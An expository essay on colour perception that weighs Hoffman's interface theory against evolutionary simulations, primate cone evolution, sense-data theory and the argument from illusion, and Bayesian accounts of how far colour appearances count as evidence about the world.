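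### Payoffs drawn at random

The theorem also gives every possible payoff function the same weight. Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* to argue that payoffs hardly ever follow the order of things in the world. With 11 amounts of water and 11 possible payoffs, their formula implies that the payoff never falls or never rises as water increases in only about two functions in a million. As the numbers of amounts and payoffs grow, the proportion falls towards zero.

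If all possible payoff functions are counted equally, most of them are very jagged. A pool of 37 units might be ideal, 38 deadly and 39 mediocre. Real payoffs rarely vary like this. Prakash and colleagues answer that counting all functions equally is the only unbiased method, and that anyone who prefers another must explain why natural selection would require it.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that if similar amounts of something had unrelated payoffs, perceiving the amount would be useless. So animals that can sense something probably live where similar amounts of it have similar payoffs. This is a good reason to reject the count of possible payoff functions, but it does not help an animal that perceives the amount rather than the payoff, because the payoff for water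 changes smoothly and still peaks at a middle amount. The same is true of oxygen, salt and blood sugar, and Hoffman and colleagues are right that such cases are common.

### Many goals and one set of colours

The pools and the robots' cans have only one use each, whereas most things in an animal's life have several. Berke and colleagues describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water but whose food is best in fresh water. If it saw pools only as good or bad for eggs, it could not tell fresh water from very salty water and would often go hungry.

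They tested the idea with a simulation like Mark's. Each of 1,000 creatures saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green, according to inherited rules. In each generation, the creatures made 100 choices among the amounts, with payoffs that depended on the current task. The creatures always knew the current task and could choose red for one task and green for another, but each amount looked the same colour in every task. Creatures with higher payoffs had more offspring, and mutations occasionally changed the colour in which an offspring saw an amount.

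Berke and colleagues counted a way of seeing as accurate if it used one colour for the smaller amounts and the other for the larger ones. Only about 1 per cent of possible ways of seeing meet this standard. After 1,500 generations with a single task, an accurate one was the most common in 8 per cent of simulations. This rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two tasks were enough if they were very different, and accurate perception won every time when their payoffs overlapped by only about 10 per cent.

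To see why, suppose that the measurer and the taster can now each add 25 units of water to a pool or drain 25 from it. The measurer adds water to red pools and drains green ones, which leaves every pool with between 25 and 75 units and an average payoff of 75. The taster can't tell whether a red pool is too empty or too full, so the best it can do is leave green pools alone and either always add to red ones or always drain them. If a flooded pool is worth nothing, it averages about 66. Hoffman and colleagues could fairly say that the measurer's colours are now the ones tuned to fitness, but then being tuned to fitness is no reason to expect perception to hide how much water there is.

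They had also considered animals with many goals, and suggested that evolution could group similar tasks and give each group its own representation. Berke and colleagues' result depends on perception not changing with the perceiver's goals, and on there being many more tasks than perceptible dimensions. Some psychologists argue that goals can alter what we see, but for colour, at least, the assumption that they don't seems about right. A tomato looks the same colour whether someone plans to eat it or throw it.

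Berke and colleagues go too far in concluding that people perceive "the world as it is". The accurate creatures in their simulation saw larger amounts as green and smaller ones as red, but nobody thinks that large amounts are really green. The creatures perceived a real order among the amounts, though the colours they saw may not exist in the world. Perceiving that order is enough for colour perception to track reality, and the simulation gives no reason to think that perception captures anything more.

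Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's conclusion holds only for animals with very simple connections to the world, such as those that respond to a single cue. Usefulness often depends on several pieces of information that mean little separately. For example, a shoe is worth picking up if it pairs with one you already have, so you need to know whether each is a left or a right shoe. In such cases, Martínez argues, the way to maximise usefulness is to work out the objective facts first.

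A simple cue can also become harmful when surroundings change. Hoffman and colleagues describe male jewel beetles in Australia that looked for glossy, dimpled brown females and swarmed over discarded beer bottles with the same features. They present the beetles as typical products of evolution, and the cue had worked for a long time, but they also report that the mistake nearly wiped out the species.

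### Whether the argument undermines itself

Biologists learned about evolution by observing animals, fossils and instrument readings. If perception hides what the world is like, it is hard to see why anyone should trust those observations or an argument that relies on them. Hoffman and colleagues reply that their conclusion applies to perception, not reasoning. Selection may well have favoured animals good at logic and arithmetic, since an animal that adds up payoffs correctly has an advantage. Prakash and colleagues add that their argument needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory, in which things vary, some variants do better, and those variants persist. This core may apply even to music and languages, and it does not assume that organisms or DNA exist.

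Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that the theory still defeats itself and that appealing to an abstract Darwinism leads to a fatal dilemma. The appeal certainly weakens the case for the theory, because abstract Darwinism does not imply that payoffs peak at intermediate values. The evidence that they do comes from thirst, oxygen and blood sugar, which we know about from observing bodies. Without that evidence, little supports the theory except the count of random functions.

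A defender could instead treat the argument as a proof by contradiction. The defender would assume that perception is accurate, infer that our biological theories are accurate too, and reject the assumption if those theories imply that perception is inaccurate. This form of argument is valid, but it shows only that at least one of its assumptions is false. That could be the assumption that evolution draws payoffs at random, or that each thing has only one use, rather than the accuracy of perception.

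### What three kinds of cone are good for

Colour vision is a good test of these ideas because biologists know roughly how ours evolved. Most mammals, including dogs, have two cone types. More than 30 million years ago, a copying error in an ancestor of the African and Asian monkeys and apes duplicated the gene for one of the cone pigments. The two copies diverged and became our genes for the L and M cone pigments.

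Most American monkeys have only one gene for the cone pigments sensitive to medium and long wavelengths. It comes in several versions and lies on the X chromosome, so a male, who has one X chromosome, has two cone types. A female who inherits different versions from her parents has three. Monkeys in the same troop, eating from the same trees, can therefore differ in colour vision, so researchers can compare them to see how a third cone type helps.

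The oldest idea about three-cone vision is that it helps monkeys find ripe fruit among leaves. In 2017 Amanda Melin and colleagues reported that wild capuchins in Costa Rica with three cone types ate fruits faster than those with two when the fruits' colours stood out against the foliage. But in 2008 Chihiro Hiramatsu and colleagues found that three cone types gave spider monkeys no advantage in foraging for fruit at close range, where differences in lightness mattered most. Melin's group had earlier found that capuchins with two cone types were better at catching camouflaged insects.

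Smith and Pokorny's figures show why the extra cone could help from a distance. Suppose a berry reflects only light of 640 nanometres and a leaf only light of 540. Neither excites S cones much, and they excite an L cone equally if the berry's light is about 3.5 times as intense. Light in a forest easily varies that much between sun and shade, so an animal without M cones could not rely on brightness to tell the two apart. But the berry excites an M cone only about 7 per cent as much as it excites an L cone, compared with about 70 per cent for the leaf, and these percentages stay the same in dimmer light.

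Young leaves may have mattered as much as fruit. Nathaniel Dominy and Peter Lucas studied the diets of chimpanzees and monkeys in Uganda and reported in 2001 that the tender, protein-rich young leaves these animals ate were often reddish. The young leaves differed from older ones mainly in how strongly they stimulated L cones relative to M cones, whereas many fruits also stood out in other ways. A third proposal, from Mark Changizi, Qiong Zhang and Shinsuke Shimojo, concerns skin. They calculated in 2006 that the L and M sensitivities are close to ideal for detecting changes in blood oxygen beneath the skin, which make a face look redder or greener. They also noted that primates with three cone types tend to have bare faces.

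These proposals are compatible, and the current uses of the extra type of cone are weak evidence of why it first spread. It may have evolved for finding food, for example, and become useful for reading faces only later, when faces became bare. But on every proposal, the extra cone type is useful only because it responds to something real. Ripening changes a fruit's pigments, ageing changes a leaf's, and blood changes colour as it gains or loses oxygen. A monkey would get no benefit from its experience of red if that experience did not vary with these changes.

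We do seem to have evolved to see the real things that were useful to see. The peak sensitivities of L and M cones are only 27 nanometres apart, while the S cones' peak is about 100 nanometres below that of the M cones. More evenly spaced cones would probably recover more of each reflectance curve. Ours are better suited to a few particular tasks, as Hoffman's theory would predict.

Unlike the taster's red and green, the colours we see do not each go with a single payoff. A red berry may be food or poison, and a red face may be a sign of health, anger or fever. But these things all reflect long wavelengths better than middle ones. Payoffs also depend on the perceiver's state, as Prakash and colleagues stress. In their example, eucalyptus leaves are worth a lot to a koala when it is hungry and nothing when it is full and looking for a mate. If colour experience simply tracked payoffs, strawberries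 would change colour during a meal, but the tenth looks as red as the first even though it is less tempting.

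## What colour experience is evidence of

A strawberry looks as red to someone who is full as to someone who is hungry, so its look is better evidence about the fruit than about the fruit's value to the eater. It is less clear what the look shows about the fruit. Many British philosophers of the early twentieth century thought that we are directly aware of a red patch, not of the strawberry, and that the patch is our reason to believe the strawberry exists.

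### Patches of colour

Bertrand Russell argued for this view in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), using the example of a table. He believed the table was brown all over, but the parts that reflected the light looked white, and different parts looked white when he moved. The table would also look different by artificial light, to a colour-blind man or through blue spectacles. Russell saw no reason to count any one of these colours as the table's own, and concluded that the table itself has no particular colour. But he could not doubt that he was seeing brown. He called the brown patch a sense datum, his term for anything "immediately known in sensation", and distinguished the patch from his awareness of it.

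In *Perception* (1932), H. H. Price argued that someone looking at a tomato can doubt whether it is a tomato, or whether any physical object is there, but not that there is a red, bulgy patch. Philosophers called such patches sense data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), most sense-data theorists agreed that sense data have the properties they appear to have, that each belongs to one person only, and that this person can be certain about them. If this is right, knowledge has a secure starting point, and something really is blue whenever the sky looks blue, even if neither the air nor the light is.

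The theory leaves everything except the patches open to doubt. Russell admitted that nobody can prove that life isn't a dream. He could not appeal to other people who saw the same table, because he knew of other people only through his own sense data. He argued instead that it is simpler to suppose that things go on existing when nobody perceives them. Suppose a cat appears in one corner of a room and later in another, and nobody sees it in between. If the cat were only a set of sense data, it would have grown hungry while it did not exist.

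Russell (1914) pointed out in *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics* that observation acquaints physicists only with patches of colour, sounds, smells and the like, but "molecules have no colour, atoms make no noise". Physicists' evidence therefore seems quite unlike the world it is evidence for.

Frank Jackson's *Perception* (1977) defended sense data without appealing to changes in how things look. Jackson argued that we see a tomato by seeing the part of its surface that faces us, and that we see that part by seeing a coloured patch with a certain shape. He then argued that the patch is mental, because only the properties that scientists recognise exist outside the mind and affect our eyes, and colour is not one of them. Reflectance realists would reject this last claim, since they think colour is a type of reflectance, which scientists do recognise. So the argument works only for people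 who have already rejected the main rival theories of colour.

### The argument from illusion

The best-known argument for sense data starts from cases where things look other than they are. Suppose that a white wall in yellowish light looks yellow to Clara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. The wall looks yellow to Clara.
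2. When something looks yellow to a person, that person is directly aware of something that is yellow.
3. The wall is white, so the yellow thing Clara is directly aware of is not the wall.
4. So Clara is not directly aware of the wall.
5. Seeing a white wall as white is the same kind of experience as seeing it as yellow.
6. So nobody is directly aware of the wall even when it looks white, and the same goes for all ordinary objects.

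The second step, which Howard Robinson named the Phenomenal Principle, is the weak one. C. D. Broad defended it in 1923 as an explanation of how things look. A penny seen at an angle looks elliptical, and he argued that if nothing elliptical is before the mind, it is hard to understand why the penny looks that shape and not another. Price thought the principle needed no defence. When a table appears brown to him, he said, he is plainly acquainted with "an actual instance of brownness".

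The principle doesn't hold for every way things can look, since a man can look guilty when nobody in the room is guilty. Its defenders can restrict it to qualities such as colour and shape, but they then have to explain why these differ from guilt. Broad's explanation also has an alternative. The wall might look yellow because Clara's visual system represents it as yellow, which it could do even if nothing yellow existed.

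The principle also leads to strange objects. A speckled hen seen at a glance appears to have many speckles but no definite number of them, and it is hard to see how a sense datum could be like that. A defender could say that a sense datum has every property it appears to have but may also have others, so it could have exactly 53 speckles without anyone noticing. In that case, people cannot be certain of everything about their sense data.

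There is another gap between the third and fourth steps. Even if Clara is directly aware of something yellow that isn't the wall, she could be directly aware of the wall as well. The argument needs the further assumption that direct awareness of the yellow thing excludes direct awareness of the wall. But anyone who rejects the Phenomenal Principle doesn't need this objection, because they don't have to accept that there is a yellow thing.

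### Austin's reply

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin attacked the argument in lectures published as *Sense and Sensibilia* in 1962, which Lawlor (2017) summarises in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*. A straight stick half in water looks bent, and Price and A. J. Ayer took such cases as reasons to believe in sense data. Austin asked why a straight thing should always have to look straight. Everyone knows that a thing can look different in different circumstances, and nobody ordinarily concludes that they are seeing a different thing each time.

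Austin also denied that experiences that seem alike must have the same kind of object. A piece of soap could look just like a lemon, though the two are very different kinds of thing. So even if Clara did see a yellow sense datum under the yellowish lamp, she might see the wall itself in daylight.

Price had an answer to this. A ball looks flat from a distance and round from nearby, and its look changes smoothly as we walk towards it. It would be odd if we were aware of a sense datum at the start of the walk and of the ball itself at the end, with no noticeable change in between. This is a better argument than the simple appeal to similarity. But if it is to show that we see a sense datum at the end of the walk, we must have seen one at the start, and the reason for thinking we did was the Phenomenal Principle.

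Austin also challenged the use of the word "real", which Russell had relied on when he asked which of the table's colours was really its own. Austin pointed out that its meaning depends on the contrast the speaker has in mind. Saying that a man's hair is not its real colour means that he dyes it, not that he is standing under a strange lamp. This is a good warning against assuming that one particular look must be the real colour, but it does not tell us how to choose between two normal viewers who disagree about a green chip.

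Austin also doubted that what we see is always evidence. Tracks outside a sty are evidence of a pig, but if the pig is in plain view, we are no longer collecting evidence, because we can see that it is a pig. Ayer (1967), in *Has Austin refuted the sense-datum theory?*, replied that a judgement about a physical thing always goes beyond what we sense. When we judge that there is a pig, we assume that it will last, that we could touch it and that other people could see it. People may not ordinarily talk of evidence in such cases, but the judgement could still be false, however many experiences support it. McKee (2020), in *A. J. Ayer on the Argument from Illusion*, writes that Ayer now said the examples of illusion were only meant to show that error is always possible.

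This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that we see only sense data. Austin is right that people who see a pig do not usually infer that it is there, but Ayer is also right that the experience makes some conclusions probable without guaranteeing them. An experience can therefore be evidence even if the person having it never reasons from it.

### Seeing the wall and representing it

Naive realists hold that when Clara sees the white wall in ordinary light, the wall and its whiteness are themselves part of her experience. This is hard to reconcile with hallucinations, since someone could have an experience that seemed exactly the same with no wall there. Many naive realists reply that the two experiences are of different kinds, although the person having them can't tell them apart. This view is called disjunctivism. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, about 16 per cent of the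 philosophers who answered in 2020 accepted or leaned towards it.

Representationalists say that the two experiences are of the same kind because both represent a white wall, just as a newspaper can report a fire that never happened in the same words as a real one. They can also say that Clara sees the wall directly when it causes her experience in the right way. They have difficulty explaining why seeing white feels like anything, since a belief that the wall is white also represents it as white and may have no feeling.

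Some recent defenders of sense data accept part of the criticism. In *A Theory of Sense-Data*, the philosopher Andrew Lee (2024) acknowledges that hardly anyone now holds the theory and tries to revive it without the Phenomenal Principle. In his version, sense data are brain states as experienced by the person who has them, and they are the means by which we perceive rather than the things we perceive. When a tomato looks red, the sense datum has a quality that Lee writes as red★, a different kind of quality from the tomato's redness. Someone who hallucinates a tomato therefore doesn't need to have anything red in their head.

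Lee's version is more plausible than Price's, but it gives up the claim that made sense data attractive as a theory of colour, namely that when the sky looks blue, there must be something blue for us to be aware of. On each of these theories, Clara's experience would have been different under another lamp or if someone had painted the wall. So we can ask what the sky's looking blue is evidence of without first deciding whether there is a blue sense datum.

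### Resemblance, structure and tracking

An experience could be faithful to the world by resembling it or by tracking some feature of it. It could also preserve the world's structure, so that things that look alike or different really are. In familiar cases, an experience is faithful in one of these ways but not another.

| Example | Resembles its subject | Preserves structure | Tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
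| A portrait that matches a stranger by pure luck | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bar chart of measured monthly rainfall | No | Yes | Yes |
| The number on the front of a bus | No | No | Yes |

Colour experience is evidence of a property of an object only if the experience would tend to differ when the property differed. A portrait that would have been the same whatever the sitter's nose looked like is not evidence of the nose's shape. The experience need not resemble the property, just as a taller bar on a rainfall chart indicates a wetter month although the bar is not wet. Similar experiences need not indicate similar properties either. Passengers can tell from a bus's number where it is going, even if the 12 goes nowhere near the 13.

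If one thing looks blue and another red, Russell wrote, we may presume some corresponding difference between them, and if both look blue, some corresponding similarity. But he thought the senses cannot acquaint us with the quality in a thing that makes it look blue. He compared our knowledge of physical space with what a man born blind can learn from others about the space that sighted people see. The man can learn how things are arranged in it, but not what it is like to see it.

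Russell held that when two objects differ in colour we may presume a corresponding physical difference, and when they look alike, a corresponding physical similarity. The first presumption is safer, since two surfaces that look alike may be metamers, which reflect light differently but match under some lighting. The similarities we see among colours also fit wavelengths badly, because violet looks close to red even though the two lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. They fit the cones' responses to surfaces much better.

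In this respect colours are rather like an index of one household's cost of living. The index weights each price by what the household buys, so it is a poor guide to the price of steel. But the household doesn't set the price of bread, and the index rises when that price does. The cones likewise weight each wavelength, and each resulting sum depends on the light.

If a perfect inversion were possible, Peter and Paul, the two men with inverted colours, would have experiences of lemons and violets that track the same features and preserve the same pattern. But their experiences of the lemon could not both resemble its colour.

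### How much a look is worth

We can measure how strongly a look supports a conclusion by comparing how probable the look would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. Let $B$ be the claim that a berry has a reflectance of the blue type. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(B\mid \text{looks blue})}{P(\text{not }B\mid \text{looks blue})}=\frac{P(\text{looks blue}\mid B)}{P(\text{looks blue}\mid \text{not }B)}\times\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not }B)}$$

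Suppose that berries look blue 95 per cent of the time when their reflectance is of the blue type and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. The first fraction on the right is then 0.95/0.05, so a blue look multiplies the odds that a berry's reflectance is of the blue type by 19. The resulting probability also depends on how common berries with that type of reflectance are.

| Berries of the blue type | Odds before looking | Odds after a blue look | Probability after a blue look |
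|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% |

If only one berry in 100 is blue, most of the berries that look blue are another colour. Looking blue is still good evidence that a berry is blue, because it raises the probability from 1 per cent to about 16. Looking again in the same light adds little, since whatever misled the picker the first time would probably mislead her again. But if she looks at the berry in a different light, and the errors in the two lights are independent, a second blue look multiplies the odds by 19 again and raises the probability to about 78 per cent.

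The same blue look does not help distinguish between two metamers. Suppose a plastic berry matches a real one in the light where the picker is standing. Each looks blue 95 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the odds between them do not change. The blue look does raise the probability of both relative to a red berry.

Two theories about berries that reflect light in the blue way might differ only in whether the berries also have the simple blueness that primitivists believe in. If a berry would look blue 95 per cent of the time on either theory, its looking blue doesn't favour either one. Someone who already believes that simple blueness always goes with the blue type of reflectance can take the look as evidence that this berry has simple blueness. But the look gives nobody a reason to believe that the two always go together.

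Russell made much the same point in 1912. "Provided certain waves reach the eye, we shall see a certain colour", he wrote, whether or not the object has any colour, so it is gratuitous to suppose it has one. He was wrong to think that the colour we see depends only on those waves. The grey rings on different backgrounds show that the surroundings matter too. His conclusion also goes too far if it covers reflectance, because an object's reflectance affects which waves reach the eye. His argument works only against a colour that would affect neither the light nor the viewer.

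A primitivist can reply that no berry could reflect light the way blue things do without also having the simple property of being blue. But if the two theories can't both describe possible worlds, no experience could favour one over the other.

### What the blue of the sky shows

The sky's blue appearance is strong evidence that skylight has an excess of short wavelengths. Thick cloud sends down light of nearly all visible wavelengths in similar proportions, and it looks white or grey. The blue appearance supports the claim that skylight excites the three cone types in certain proportions, but many different spectra, called metamers, would do the same, including the right mixture of blue and white light. The appearance also doesn't show whether scattering or ozone is mainly responsible for the blue.

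The way blue and violet look is weak evidence that there is a boundary between them in light. People would see bands in a rainbow even if the spectrum were perfectly continuous, so seeing bands is little evidence for or against light coming in separate kinds. In the ideal sky that Smith calculated, blue light is not stronger than violet. The boundary people see is much better evidence about human eyes and languages than about the sky.

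Philosophers disagree about whether the sky's blue look is evidence that it has blueness as it appears. Naive realists who think we are in direct contact with colours say it is, unless something has gone wrong. Eliminativists say the sky would look the same without any such property. Chalmers's perfect blue, which belongs only to Eden, is one such property. Relationalists don't need the sky to have it, because they think the sky can be blue for us without being blue in itself. Looking more carefully will not settle the dispute, because the sky would look the same on each view.

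### From constructed to unreliable

Colours can be a good guide to the world even if the brain constructs them, though people who say it does often conclude otherwise. A CT scanner's computer constructs a picture of a slice through a patient's chest from many X-ray measurements. Nobody has seen the slice, and the shades of grey are a convention, but doctors trust the picture because a tumour would have changed it.

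The argument would be valid if we added the premise that a constructed experience would have been the same whatever the world was like. This is true of some colour experiences, such as the red spot people see after a camera flash, whether or not anything in front of them is red. But it is false of colour experience in general, since an unripe tomato looks different from a ripe one. The spot is misleading because its colour doesn't depend on the scene in front of the viewer. Construction can't be what makes it misleading, since the brain constructs accurate experiences too.

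An experience can be a reliable guide to the world without resembling it. The bar chart and the bus number don't resemble what they represent, and nobody thinks they are unreliable for that reason. So Newton's remark that rays are not coloured does not by itself show that colour experience is unreliable.

The inference is more promising against simple colours. If the brain would construct an experience of blue from the same signals whether or not the sky had a simple blueness, the experience is not evidence of that blueness. This argument is valid, but primitivists dispute that the brain would construct the same experience without the simple blueness, and learning more about how it constructs colours would probably not change their minds.

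### If shape and size are no better than colour

All this assumes that we know about reflectances, tumours and berries, which people learned about by using their eyes. Scientists, for example, read the position of a pointer or the height of a line on a graph. If the arguments against colour perception also apply to the perception of shape and size, it is unclear what anyone could check colours against.

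In George Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, discusses smells and sounds and then argues that colours are not in bodies either. Clouds look red and purple from a distance but are only mist close up. A microscope reveals colours that the naked eye does not see, and things look different colours by candlelight. Hylas can't say which distance, which kind of eye or which light shows a thing's true colour, and he agrees that colours are not in bodies.

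Philonous then applies the same argument to size. A mite must see its own foot as fair-sized, although we can barely make it out, and one foot can't have two sizes. An object looks ten or a hundred times larger as we approach it, though it hasn't changed. If we look at something with one eye bare and the other at a microscope, it looks smooth to the first and uneven to the second. He argues that speed and hardness vary between perceivers too. If such variation shows that colour exists only in the mind, it shows the same of size, shape, motion and solidity.

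Berkeley thought that tables consist of ideas, and so are just as we perceive them. A sceptic who believes that tables exist outside the mind can use the same examples to argue that we have no idea what they are like. The argument is very good against anyone who rejects colours only because they vary. Locke, for example, would have needed some other reason to treat shape differently.

But many variations in apparent size are what we should expect if the real size stays the same. David Hume argued that we don't see the real table, because the table we see gets smaller as we walk away and the real one does not. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 that a thing's appearance can change when the thing doesn't. A table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees of our view from two metres away and about 14 degrees from four. If it still took up 28 degrees from four metres, it would have to have grown. So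 the shrinking appearance is evidence that the table has stayed the same size.

Similarly, the mite's foot looks large to the mite and tiny to us because each of us compares it with our own body. The mite and a person with a microscope could still agree that the foot is a tenth as long as the leg.

Shape and size also have the advantage that we can check them in several ways. Russell gives the example of two houses on a road. The one that looks nearer takes less time to reach on foot, other people say it is nearer, and the map shows the same. A coin that looks elliptical from the side feels round, rolls smoothly and fits a round slot. Each check could be wrong, but if they would fail for different reasons, their agreement is strong evidence, as when two looks at a berry in different lights agree.

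A determined sceptic will say that the checks are not independent. One brain produces both sight and touch, and Hoffman's interface theory treats shape and space, like colour, as features of the interface. Instruments help, because a tape measure and a laser rangefinder work on different physical principles, but someone still has to read them. Checking cannot rule out an error that affects all our senses and instruments in the same way. But the sceptic can no longer cite the microscope or the clouds as evidence, because those examples assume that we can tell when a thing has stayed the same and only its appearance has changed. Russell granted that doubts this general could logically be true, but he saw no reason to believe them.

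Colour does better on these tests than people often suppose. Touch can't distinguish a red counter from a green one, but a colorimeter or a black-and-white camera with a red filter can. These instruments detect the feature that colour experience tracks. They can't show whether anything in the counter resembles the redness we experience, but if Russell was right about physical space, rulers can't show that a table resembles the shape we see either. The remaining difference, as Van Gulick pointed out, is that shapes affect many processes that involve no perceivers, while colours affect few if any.
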